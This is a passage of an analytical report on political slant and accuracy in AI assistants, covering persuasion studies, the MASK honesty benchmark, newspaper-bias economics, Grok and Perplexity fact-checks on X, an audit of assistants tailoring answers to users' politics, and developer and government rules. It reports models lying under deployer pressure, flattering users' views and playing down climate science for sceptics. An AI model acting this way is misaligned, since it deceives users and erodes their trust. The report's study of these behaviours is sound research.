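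The errors could also come from the models' training text. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* notes that right-leaning members of the public and party elites tend to share more inaccurate information online than people on the left. A model asked to argue for Trump will draw on his supporters' arguments, including false ones. This would explain why the gap depends so much on the candidate. It may also explain why the gap narrows, if a chatbot opens with familiar campaign claims and then has to answer a voter's particular points.

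If that is the cause, better sources should help, and there is a hint that they do. The chatbot in the American experiment combined GPT-4o with Perplexity, an AI search service. Its opening messages scored 66 on average, compared with 54 for GPT-4o alone and 62 for the best of the 12 other models. The improvement is modest, and the chatbot differed from the other models in more than its sources.

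The choice of topics also matters. TruthfulQA's sensitive questions include many about conspiracies, and the Obama question concerns a falsehood that circulated on the right. A test built from falsehoods that appeal to the left, such as the claim that no study has ever found job losses from a minimum wage, might expose errors in left-slanted models instead. Lin and colleagues also found that their chatbots were less accurate about candidates' personalities than about their policies.

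Instructions to play a character also make errors harder to interpret. When Korver and colleagues told a model to act as a right-wing person, it had to predict what such a person would say about religion or conspiracies. A wrong answer may be a caricature of a conservative or a faithful imitation of some conservatives, but a deployer who asked for accurate answers from a conservative point of view would get neither. In Saeed and Razniewski's encyclopedia experiment, described earlier, political personas were told to write factual articles, and their accuracy differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

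Finally, models usually lean left by default, so a right-leaning slant requires a larger change. In the June 2026 test of political questions that The Decoder reported, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%. A larger change might do more damage. If so, right-trained Llama should have done worse than left-trained Llama in the logic test, but it did better.

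Ordinary assistants don't show a neat relationship between the direction of their political slant and their accuracy. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, tested four in May 2026, ahead of the American midterm elections. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives their accuracy as 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. Claude and Grok were about equally inaccurate, though they leaned in opposite directions. These companies' models differ in far more than politics, so the comparison can't measure how much a slant reduces accuracy, but differences between companies can clearly be larger than any effect of direction.

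False claims in partisan text seem the most convincing explanation for the American gap, because they account for how large it is, why it depends on the candidate and why it shrinks over the conversation. The selection of questions is probably the most important factor in Korver and colleagues' results, where the rightward pattern disappears on questions about law and economics.

### Does training for truth move a model left?

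This dispute predates the persuasion studies. In 2024, as described earlier, Fulay and colleagues reported that reward models trained only to prefer true statements usually preferred left-leaning political statements too. Some readers may take this as evidence that the truth leans left, in which case a right-leaning slant would reduce accuracy almost by definition.

The details make that reading doubtful. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Pythia, a family of small models with public training data, on four collections of true and false statements: scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions, and simple facts written by other models. Before the researchers removed the political items they found, such items made up only about 2% of the collection on common misconceptions and less than 1% of the others. Larger models usually leaned further left despite training on the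 same statements.

If scientific consensus caused the lean, the lean should be strongest on topics with a lot of relevant science. But adding the study's overall effect to its effect for each topic shows that the truth-trained models scored left-leaning statements higher by about 0.23 reward points on labour unions and only 0.07 on climate change. On the death penalty, they scored right-leaning statements higher by 0.15. Whether a country should execute murderers is largely a question of values, which a model can't answer by learning facts about subjects like chemistry.

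Fulay and colleagues also tested whether the lean came from wording. False statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more negatives such as "not", for example. They trained a much simpler model that counts sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean after training on the model-written facts, so wording may be the cause there, but not after training on the other three collections. Pythia may instead have linked certain political opinions with reliable-sounding text during pretraining, and training for truth may have strengthened the link.

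The study also tested what reward models prefer, not what an assistant says. The later persuasion experiments checked the claims models made, and their results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that truth leans left. If that rule held, there should be a sizeable gap in Canada and some difference on both sets of TruthfulQA questions.

### Lies or mistakes?

Lin and colleagues describe the pro-Trump chatbot as "much more dishonest" than the pro-Harris one, but their experiment measured only accuracy. To show that the chatbot lied, they would have had to ask the same model, in neutral terms, whether each false claim was true.

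Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, described in the first section, makes that comparison. If a model's neutral answers keep changing, MASK counts the model as having no belief to contradict.

Several kinds of MASK test resemble a deployer's instructions. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard for the benchmark, the system prompt in 27% of the tests privately gives the model certain facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. A company that wanted its chatbot to reassure customers about a product it knew was faulty would put the model in the same position. In another 12%, someone asks the model to write disinformation.

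The results differ greatly between models. The leaderboard's honesty score is the percentage of cases in which a model does not lie:

honesty score = 100% − share of lies

| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning | 95.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, with extended reasoning | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 60.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 44.5 |

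Most of these scores are above the 46% maximum reported earlier, partly because they count evasive answers as honest. Evasions and missing beliefs make up about 25–35% of responses, so a model can score well by never committing to an answer.

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a 2026 project, covers seven models released after the original study. Most followed the old pattern, in which models trained with more computing power are more accurate but lie at least as often under pressure. Two models, which the preview doesn't name, were much more honest than that pattern predicts and were also among the most accurate. According to the preview, the prompts are designed to provoke lies, so the rates don't measure how often a model lies in ordinary use.

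A deployer therefore can't assume that a capable model will refuse to lie for it, or that it will comply. When Ren and colleagues told models to "always be honest", their honesty improved by about 12%, but many still lied. A deployer that wants a slant could add a similar instruction to its prompt, though nobody has reported how well it works alongside an instruction to favour one party.

Many of the false claims in the persuasion studies were probably negligent falsehoods in Evans and colleagues' sense, meaning that the chatbots stated things they had weak grounds for. Deliberate lying is less likely because the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' study were instructed to stay factual, so lying would have meant disobeying. Settled false beliefs don't explain why GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, since the model had the same parameters, and therefore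 the same underlying knowledge, under every prompt. The deployer who asked for so much evidence shares the blame for these falsehoods.

MASK is also poorly suited to measuring subtler slants. Its judge treats "all scientific evidence indicates" as a definite claim but "some people say" as no claim. An assistant that answers every question about wages with "many economists say that minimum wages destroy jobs" could therefore count as evasive, which would raise its honesty score.

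### Slant, data and the order to persuade

Trying to persuade is the clearest cause of lost accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues' models argued for an assigned position under every prompt, so taking a side can't explain the extra errors under the most persuasive one. A deployer that wants a conservative or progressive assistant can avoid much of this inaccuracy by not asking it to persuade users.

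Bad training data may also reduce accuracy, though the evidence is less clear. Training on slanted economics answers, which Graham and colleagues had checked for accuracy, barely changed arithmetic scores, whereas their pseudoscience training lowered them by 16 points. Hackenburg and colleagues even made Llama more accurate by fine-tuning it on conversations that had changed people's minds. So training a model to argue doesn't have to make it less accurate if the examples are good. The right-trained Mistral is a warning about what can happen when nobody has vetted the examples.

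Some of the loss in accuracy seems to depend on which side a deployer picks. The pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots ran on the same system, with the same aim and the same instruction to be factual, but one was much less accurate. The gap was small in Canada and absent in the argument over psychedelics, so it seems to depend more on the candidates and claims than on left and right. A deployer probably takes a smaller risk by having its assistant favour lower taxes than by having it promote a politician, because the assistant can argue from published economics instead of campaign material. Neither persuasion study tested this directly, because all their chatbots were instructed to persuade.

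Better data and a calmer prompt would not prevent misleading omissions such as the selective minimum-wage answers in the first section, which would pass both MASK and a fact-check.

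## When audiences and checkable facts limit a slant

A slanted newspaper can lose readers who dislike the slant, and events can prove its reports wrong. Economists who have modelled these pressures find that they sometimes push owners away from the truth rather than towards it, and that a paper can gain trust by slanting its reports even when its readers want only accurate news.

### How slant can look like quality

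In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) studied readers who can't directly observe a newspaper's quality and have to judge it by its reports. A low-quality newspaper makes more mistakes than a good one, so a reader who is fairly sure of something will suspect a newspaper that reports the opposite. If a newspaper announced that scientists had achieved cold fusion, most readers would sensibly conclude that it had bad sources.

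Suppose a reader thinks it 75% likely that her city's minimum-wage rise cost jobs. She also thinks her paper is equally likely to be excellent, and so always right, or ordinary, and right 80% of the time. After reading a report, she applies Bayes' rule:

P(excellent | report) = P(report | excellent) / [P(report | excellent) + P(report | ordinary)]

She expects an excellent paper to report job losses with probability 0.75, and an ordinary one with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The second term is the chance that the ordinary paper reports losses by mistake.

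| Report | Chance from an excellent paper | Chance from an ordinary paper | Reader's new belief that the paper is excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | 75% | 65% | 54% |
| No jobs lost | 25% | 35% | 42% |

Now suppose the paper is ordinary and its reporter has found no job losses. An editor who started with the same expectations as the reader should now think it 57% likely that no jobs were lost. The honest report is more likely to be right, but it would lower the paper's reputation from 50% to 42%, while a report of job losses would raise it to 54%. An editor who cares about the paper's reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to print the story that is less likely to be right.

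The incentive changes if readers soon learn the truth. A paper's reputation rises to 56% if its report proves right and falls to zero if it proves wrong, because only an ordinary paper makes such an error. The editor can then expect a reputation of about 0.57 × 56% = 32% from the honest report and 0.43 × 56% = 24% from the slanted one. With these numbers, the honest report gives the higher expected reputation if the chance that readers will learn the truth is above 60%. This simplified version assumes that readers expect honest reporting. In the full model they allow for slant, so a welcome report improves the paper's reputation less.

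Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict little slant in weather forecasts, sports predictions and share tips, and more in coverage of foreign wars, tax policy and climate science, where the outcome is distant or hard to observe. They note that local sports columnists don't excessively favour the home team when they forecast results, which readers can check within days.

Competition also reduces slant in this model, because a rival's report can expose a distortion. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that television news treated George W. Bush and Al Gore more equally before the 2000 election in markets with more competition. But who owns the outlets matters more than how many there are, because adding outlets need not reduce the slant if one company owns them all.

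### When competition divides the market

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, make a different assumption about readers, which is that they enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Readers also dislike blatant slant, so a paper has to balance the two. The satisfaction a reader gets from a report is:

satisfaction = *u* − χ*s*² − φ(*n* − *b*)² − *P*

Here *u* is the basic value of reading the paper, *s* is the amount of slant, *n* is the news as the paper presents it, *b* is what the reader believes and *P* is the price. The constants χ and φ measure how much the reader dislikes slant and contradiction. If the paper's data are *d*, then *n* = *d* + *s*, and the slant that pleases the reader most is:

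*s* = φ(*b* − *d*) / (χ + φ)

A reader who dislikes slant and being contradicted equally will prefer a report halfway between the data and their own belief. If unemployment rose by 0.2 percentage points and the reader expected a rise of 1 point, they would most enjoy a story that gives the impression it rose by 0.6 points.

A newspaper can slant a story without printing anything false by leaving out facts in a way that misleads readers. Mullainathan and Shleifer describe two such stories about a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate without the old one and quotes an economist who blames the government. The other, headlined "Turnaround in Sight", reports the small increase without the rate itself and quotes an optimistic market strategist.

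When all readers share a belief, two competing newspapers slant the same way, and competition lowers their prices but not their slant. When readers are divided, competition makes each paper more slanted. Two similar papers would have to compete on price, so each moves towards one end of the audience, where it can charge loyal readers more. A conscientious reader of both papers can still work out roughly what happened, because the two slants tend to cancel, but most people read only one.

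In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a competing newspaper can expose a falsehood, while in Mullainathan and Shleifer's it can offer a different audience a more agreeable version of events. Gentzkow and Shapiro also find that newspapers may divide the market if readers start with different expectations, which narrows the difference between the two models.

It is hard to tell from behaviour which kind of reader is more common. In a well-known experiment, people rated studies of the death penalty as better done when the results supported their view. Many researchers take this as evidence that people like confirmation, but Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that a reader who only wants the truth would do the same. The distinction matters to a deployer because evidence can win back a user who wants the truth but may drive away one who wants agreement.

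### How news audiences have reacted

Italian viewers partly resisted a slant in public television. When Silvio Berlusconi, who owned the country's largest private television group, became prime minister in 2001, his government gained influence over the public broadcaster. Durante and Knight, in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (2012), found that news on the main public channel moved to the right, as measured by how long politicians from each side spoke. Some left-leaning viewers switched to a public channel that the left still controlled, which offset part of the change but also left the two sides watching different news.

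Readers of *The Washington Post* reacted faster. In October 2024 its owner, Jeff Bezos, stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. NPR reported that readers cancelled about 250,000 digital subscriptions, roughly a tenth of the total, within days. In February 2025 Bezos announced that the opinion pages would promote "personal liberties and free markets", and NPR counted at least 75,000 more cancellations in two days.

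The *Post*'s readers left over public decisions by an owner whose name they knew, not over inaccurate reporting. Sinclair's viewers had no public decision like that to react to, and they barely changed their habits. A deployer that adds a slant through a hidden system prompt may likewise lose few users unless somebody publishes the prompt.

People may also tolerate a slant they dislike. In *Demand for Online News under Government Control* (2022), Simonov and Rao found that the average reader of Russian online news disliked pro-government slant. State-controlled sites still kept large audiences, partly because readers valued their coverage of subjects that weren't politically sensitive. An assistant has an even wider range of uses. To avoid its slanted answers about tax, someone who relies on it for spreadsheets and recipes would have to give up that help too, or at least learn a new product.

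The most troubling case is Fox News, whose audience wanted to hear something false. On election night in 2020, Fox was the first major network to project that Joe Biden had won Arizona. Angry viewers began switching to Newsmax, a smaller channel further to the right. Fox then broadcast claims that machines made by Dominion Voting Systems had rigged the election. Messages disclosed in Dominion's lawsuit showed that Fox hosts and executives privately dismissed those claims and worried about losing viewers. When a Fox reporter fact-checked a tweet by Donald Trump about Dominion, the host Tucker Carlson told colleagues that she should be fired because she was hurting the company.

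Fox paid Dominion $787.5 million in April 2023 to settle the defamation case. The falsehood was costly, but the settlement came almost two and a half years after the broadcasts, and in the meantime Fox's viewers had punished it for being accurate. Dominion could sue because the broadcasts had named it, whereas someone who lies about the minimum wage doesn't defame anyone.

### Why assistants might stay accurate

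Dan Williams, a philosopher who writes the newsletter Conspicuous Cognition, argues that market pressure will work better on AI assistants. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* introduced the word "technocratising" for AI's effect on public debate. He means that assistants are returning influence to experts after social media shifted it to popular opinion.

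Part of Williams's argument is about what AI companies sell. According to Roper's (2026) summary in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, they hope to make huge profits by giving everyone access to expert-level intelligence. Highly partisan or misleading answers make the product worse and expose the company to lawsuits and embarrassment. These companies also want customers of every political persuasion and in many countries, so an answer that pleases one party's supporters may drive away the other's. The Ukrainian site Hvylya reports Williams's point that Elon Musk can spread falsehoods among admirers on X with little consequence, but an equally unreliable assistant would lose users.

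Williams also argues on technical grounds that it is very hard to build a system that is reliable on almost everything but spreads conspiracy theories and quack science. The experiments on implanted beliefs support this for falsehoods that conflict with much of what the model has learned, but less so for small, isolated ones.

Williams's main example is Grok. He argues that its answers resemble those of its competitors despite Musk's efforts, and that even Grokipedia is generally more reliable than Musk's posts. That comparison with Musk's posts is a weak test, however, and the earlier comparisons with Wikipedia suggest that a product can be accurate enough for Williams and still have a slant.

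Burn-Murdoch, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, tested the idea using tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society. All the major assistants nudged conversations away from extreme positions and closer to experts' views. Grok did this too, but on average it steered conversations towards the centre-right. Commercial pressure may therefore limit a mass-market assistant's slant without eliminating it.

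Broadcasting offers a precedent. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) notes that on a typical evening in the 1960s, about 90% of American viewers watched the news on one of three networks. All three wanted the widest possible audience, which discouraged unusual opinions, and they relied heavily on politicians, military officers and other official sources. Their coverage produced broad agreement about basic facts, but it also helped the government wage a war on false pretences. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, outlets similarly have no reason to challenge a mistaken belief that nearly all their customers share. If expert opinion is wrong, assistants that compete for everyone's trust may all repeat the error.

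The networks dominated because television was expensive and frequencies were limited. Cable removed much of that barrier, and Fox News and MSNBC then built businesses on partisan audiences. According to Hvylya, Williams accepts that the present situation with AI may also be temporary.

### Chatbots for one side

Starting a partisan chatbot is much cheaper than starting a cable channel. A deployer can rent a model that cost someone else billions of dollars and add a system prompt. The deployer doesn't have to please a broad public, and a party or campaign group may not need revenue from users.

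Such products already exist. *Wired* reported in February 2024 that Gab, a social network popular with the far right, had instructed some of its chatbots to deny the Holocaust. In August 2025, Donald Trump's media company added an AI search tool that uses Perplexity's technology to its social network, Truth Social. Axios found that the tool relied heavily on conservative outlets such as Fox News. Other journalists received answers that contradicted Trump on tariffs and the 2020 election, so choosing the tool's sources had not been enough to keep its answers in line with his claims.

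Both products have far smaller audiences than ChatGPT, and people who seek out a partisan chatbot may already agree with it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper on AI and political information, predicts in its abstract that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it transforms them. If so, niche chatbots would change few votes, but they could still make their users more confident in false claims, and those users would have less reason to leave than a politically mixed audience would.

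A large assistant can also attract one side without giving up the other. xAI's "non-woke" advertising for Grok makes sense as a way to win conservatives from competitors that many of them distrust. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's terms, xAI is positioning Grok away from its rivals and towards an underserved part of the market. More competition, the usual remedy, would then produce more varied slants but not necessarily more accurate assistants.

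### Users who don't shop around

Williams's argument assumes that users can easily leave a bad assistant, but many encounter one inside a product they already use. xAI has absorbed X, and Carrigan (2025) points out that this ties Grok to a network where millions of people talk to it and supply text for its training. A person reading a post on X can tag Grok in a reply, but would usually have to leave the page to ask a competitor.

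Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from March to May 2025. Nearly 80% of the requests were replies within existing threads. Users asked Grok to verify a claim in 17.8% of requests and asked for information in another 36.6%. Politics was the most common topic, at 38% of exchanges. Most use was casual. 76.8% of users called on Grok only once, and the answers usually reached small audiences. These people had hardly chosen Grok the way a subscriber chooses a newspaper.

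A convenient assistant may also weaken competing services that could expose its errors. X already had Community Notes, in which users write corrections and vote on them. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that used three months of data from before Grok's arrival to project how the programme would have developed without it. In the three months after Grok arrived, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

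Other changes at X could have caused some of that decline. Bobek and colleagues also found no sign that asking Grok about a post made a later community correction less likely. Both findings could be true, because Grok could draw volunteers away from the programme as a whole without affecting which posts the remaining volunteers correct. If Community Notes shrinks, X's users will lose a source of correction that reaches more people than a reply in a thread. The same company owns Grok and Community Notes, and Gentzkow and Shapiro expect additional sources to help least when they share an owner.

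Roper argues more broadly that AI companies have replaced media owners as gatekeepers and have even less interest than a typical newspaper in challenging the powerful. They can also alter the evidence users would need to catch a slant. Roper's example is Google, which has tested replacing publishers' headlines with its own. In the unemployment example above, the headline supplied much of the slant.

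### Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers

The best evidence on how well an owner's politics and an assistant's accuracy can coexist comes from X itself. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks made between February and September 2025. The users had sent them to Grok or to Perplexity, which ran a similar bot on the network. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. (Indicator's account of the study gives a total of almost 1.4 million.)

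For 100 of the posts, the researchers compared the bots' verdicts with those of human fact-checkers.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok's bot on X with human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's bot on X with human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

Both bots did significantly worse than the humans, but the human standard was modest. If fact-checkers agree with one another less than two-thirds of the time, many of these posts must have been hard to judge, and a user can't easily show that a bot's verdict was wrong.

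Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot on X did, and their agreement was not significantly different from that among the humans. *The New York Times* found that Grok was more neutral without xAI's political instructions, but those instructions may not explain the gap, because Perplexity's bot didn't have them and scored almost as low as Grok's. Conditions on X, such as short replies or confusing threads, may have hurt both bots' accuracy. Whatever the cause, the model that a business uses through the API can be more accurate than the public bot with the same name.

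Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Earlier research with professional fact-checkers and ordinary people found the same pattern. Users chose which posts to ask about, and people in both parties were more likely to ask about Republicans' posts, so the figures don't measure how often either party's supporters post falsehoods in general. Still, Grok often contradicted the side its owner favours, which supports Williams. This doesn't rule out a slant, because nobody knows what verdicts the same bot would have given without xAI's instructions.

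When Grok and Perplexity judged the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other false, and in the remaining third they differed less sharply. A user who asked both would therefore often learn that a claim was contested. But few people seem to ask both, and users already divide by party. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity.

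The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's model would lead us to expect this drawback of slant. If people think a source favours one party, they will discount what it tells them, even when it is right. This may be acceptable to xAI as long as Grok gains enough trust among Republicans. It is a greater problem for the public, because Democrats may ignore accurate corrections from Grok, and Republicans who trust it may accept inaccurate ones.

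### Claims that users can't check

A user finds out within seconds if a program written by an assistant doesn't run, but may never find out that its account of the minimum wage was one-sided. The reputation model therefore predicts that competition will make assistants good at coding long before it makes them balanced on economics. Success at coding could even make one-sided answers a worse problem, because a person who has watched an assistant fix fifty bugs has good reason to think it knows what it is talking about.

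Ordinary users can't verify climate science either, but researchers and journalists can check an assistant's answers against a well-known scientific consensus and embarrass the company if they find errors. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested whether assistants still state such facts when a user doesn't want to hear them. In its main experiment, scripted users talked to six systems in July 2026. Some users revealed that they doubted climate science, while others revealed that they accepted it. All then asked for the system's view and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 10, where 10 matched the scientific consensus.

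All six systems scored at least 9.6 when they had no information about the user. For the most sceptical users, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 scored above 9.8. Google's Gemma 4 scored 9.5 when it took a position but often avoided sceptics' questions. Grok 4.3 fell from 9.6 to 6.8. In most of its answers to sceptics, it accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is. It took the sceptic's side outright in 22% of its answers to one group of sceptical users and 31% of its answers to the other.

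Grok had evidently learned the consensus, since it gave that answer to users it knew nothing about. This suggests a failure of honesty more than a lack of knowledge, although the audit didn't test what the model represents as true. The result also weakens the idea that checkable facts automatically constrain an assistant. They constrained most of the systems, but a company can let its assistant distort facts for users who will be pleased by the distortion and are the least likely to complain.

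### A slant for each reader

An assistant may adapt its slant to each user even if its deployer never asks it to, because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that match their views.

The audit tested this with abortion. Its scripted users, who ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, revealed their views over the course of an ordinary chat, then asked whether abortion should be legal. Later they asked each system to guess their ideology. Finally they raised a new topic, asking whether people should "just have free access to guns". The researcher ran 50 conversations for each combination of system and identity.

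The table gives the average scores of answers that took a position. On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. On guns, 0 means free access and 10 means strict control.

| System | Abortion, strongly liberal user | Abortion, strongly conservative user | Guns, strongly liberal user | Guns, strongly conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.40 | 4.82 | 5.52 | 5.67 |
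| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.21 | 0.09 | 2.99 | 2.54 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 8.35 | 6.65 | 5.43 | 5.33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4.05 | 0.07 | 4.46 | 3.08 |

All four models moved towards the user's position on abortion. GPT-5.5 usually answered, but the other three declined to take a position at least three-quarters of the time. Claude gave strongly conservative users a position in 35% of its answers and refused almost everyone else. Gemma refused every question about abortion and guns.

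Only Grok's answers on guns shifted with the views the user had shown on abortion. Each step from conservative to liberal on the five-step scale moved its answers 0.27 points towards gun control. Nearly all of this shift came from its answers to strongly conservative users. When Grok took a position, 35% of its answers to these users were a plain "Yes" to free access to guns, compared with 6% for moderately conservative or undecided users and none for liberals.

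The size of this effect is uncertain because the two judges scored one-word answers differently. The slope was 0.43 with GPT-5.5 as the only judge, but with Claude Opus 4.8 alone it was 0.11 and could have been chance. However, Claude gave "Yes" and "No" the same score, which hides the difference being measured. The count of plain "Yes" answers doesn't depend on either judge's scale, so the effect is probably real. The set-up made it easier to find, because Grok had to state its guess about the user's politics just beforehand. In ordinary use, a model might be less likely to carry its impression of a user from one subject to another.

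On abortion and guns, Grok's answers moved to the conservative end of the scale for conservative users but stayed near the middle for liberal users. Flattery alone doesn't explain this, because a system that only flattered users would have agreed with liberals too, as Grok did with every user in a control test about pineapple on pizza. The pattern combines demand-side slant, which adapts to the user, with a limit that favours conservatives. The audit can't establish whether xAI intended either part.

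Personalised slant removes one of the few protections in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. Their conscientious reader can buy two newspapers and compare them. Someone who asks an assistant about abortion sees one answer and cannot tell that a neighbour got a different one. Asking a second assistant may not help if that one also adapts to the user. The problem could grow as assistants remember more about their users. Aisvarya Chandrasekar warned in Columbia Journalism Review in April 2026 that chatbots' memories could leave people "insulated from the truth by the very tools they use to seek it".

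## What the rules let a deployer do

Users can rarely see a slant well enough to punish the company behind it, so the limits on slant depend largely on what developers and governments allow. A deployer that rents a model has to accept the developer's rules, which vary. OpenAI lets a deployer give an assistant one-sided opinions without telling the user, while Anthropic is much stricter about deceiving users. The US government's rules cover only the AI it buys.

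### OpenAI ranks the deployer above the user

OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), every instruction has a level of authority, and higher levels prevail over lower ones:

1. Root rules, such as the ban on helping with mass violence, which nobody can override.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set or change.
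3. Instructions from the developer, OpenAI's word for a customer who builds a product on its models. This is the outside deployer.
4. Instructions from the user.
5. Guidelines, which the context alone can displace.

Objectivity is a user-level default, so a deployer can switch it off with an explicit instruction. In OpenAI's example, a deployer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. OpenAI approves the reply "No" followed by an argument, and marks a neutral reply that offers to present various perspectives as a violation. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the deployer has changed the default.

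The rule against lying is at the same level. It covers making false statements and withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, but a deployer can explicitly override it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a company doesn't want users to know that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4. When a user asks directly, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. The model's instructions include that fact, so the reply is a lie by any ordinary definition.

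OpenAI sets limits, but it enforces many of them against the deployer instead of having the model refuse. A deployer can lose its account for some forms of intentional deception, which violate OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI also says it won't allow its models to be used for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". The model must never steer users towards an agenda "of its own", whether by concealing facts or by selective emphasis, but that rule doesn't cover the deployer's agenda.

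OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where users expect objectivity. Third parties who customise it must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine a user's ability to form an informed opinion.

The company's stated reason for trusting deployers elsewhere is that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive. That may be true of a chatbot that refuses to answer questions, but it is much less convincing for a slanted one, since Sinclair's viewers hardly reacted to a slant they could watch every evening.

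OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), deployers and users can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not treat a guess about what they would like to hear as such a request. Several systems tilted their answers on abortion towards each user's politics, which a model that followed this rule wouldn't do. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who compared the two versions line by line, found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). He also thinks many of the new examples are too easy to teach a model anything about hard cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

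### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on ranked rules. It names three "principals" whose wishes Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the *operators* who build products on Claude, and the users. Anthropic may add guidelines on specific subjects, but these should never conflict with the constitution.

An operator can give Claude another name and personality, limit it to certain topics and have it withhold some information. It can also ask for less balance than Claude would offer by default. But it can't turn Claude against the people Claude is talking to. Even when playing another AI character, Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Mowshowitz quotes this rule in full in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

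The constitution's standard of honesty is close to the broad standard in the first section, because it counts false impressions created by selective framing as deception. Persuasive writing and role-play that the *user* has set up are exempt, since the user knows what they are getting. Someone who puts a plain question to a secretly partisan assistant does not know that the answer is slanted. An operator's instruction to argue one side therefore falls under both the rules on changing defaults and the rules on honesty. It is permissible as long as users understand the arrangement, but it becomes deception once they rely on the answer as neutral.

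Claude has to judge where exactly that happens. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. Claude could therefore follow a deployer's slanted prompt on one question and resist the same prompt on another.

xAI's most detailed public guidance on politics is in Grok's system prompts, which have asked for independent analysis and sources representing all sides. These prompts are instructions to the model, so they don't tell an outside deployer what it may do. Nor do they bind xAI, which rewrote them several times in one week in July 2025. When xAI is both developer and deployer, nobody above it in the chain can object to a slant.

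### Buying AI for the US government

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires language models bought by federal agencies to follow two principles. In December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which explains how to apply them.

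The principle of *truth-seeking* requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle of *ideological neutrality* bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompted those judgements or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

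The exception applies only to neutrality. An agency's assistant could argue against a higher minimum wage if an employee asked it to, but it couldn't claim that every study finds heavy job losses. If the employee asked a factual question, the selective answer from the first section would probably break the rules too, because it hides the uncertainty.

Two parts of the neutrality principle are loose. OMB doesn't define "readily accessible", so it isn't clear whether publishing a system prompt on GitHub would be enough, or whether users have to see a notice in the conversation. The word "intentionally" also excludes most spillover. A company that trains a model on conservative economics and accidentally changes its answers about prisons has not intentionally encoded anything about prisons.

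The order is also less neutral than its principles. Its example of an ideological agenda is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). As worded, the principles forbid a hidden slant to the right as firmly as one to the left, but a cautious vendor may worry mainly about the kind of slant the president named.

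To check compliance, agencies collect information from vendors at two levels.

| Information | When the agency asks for it |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Always |
| Summaries of the model, the system or its training data | Always |
| Guides for users | Always |
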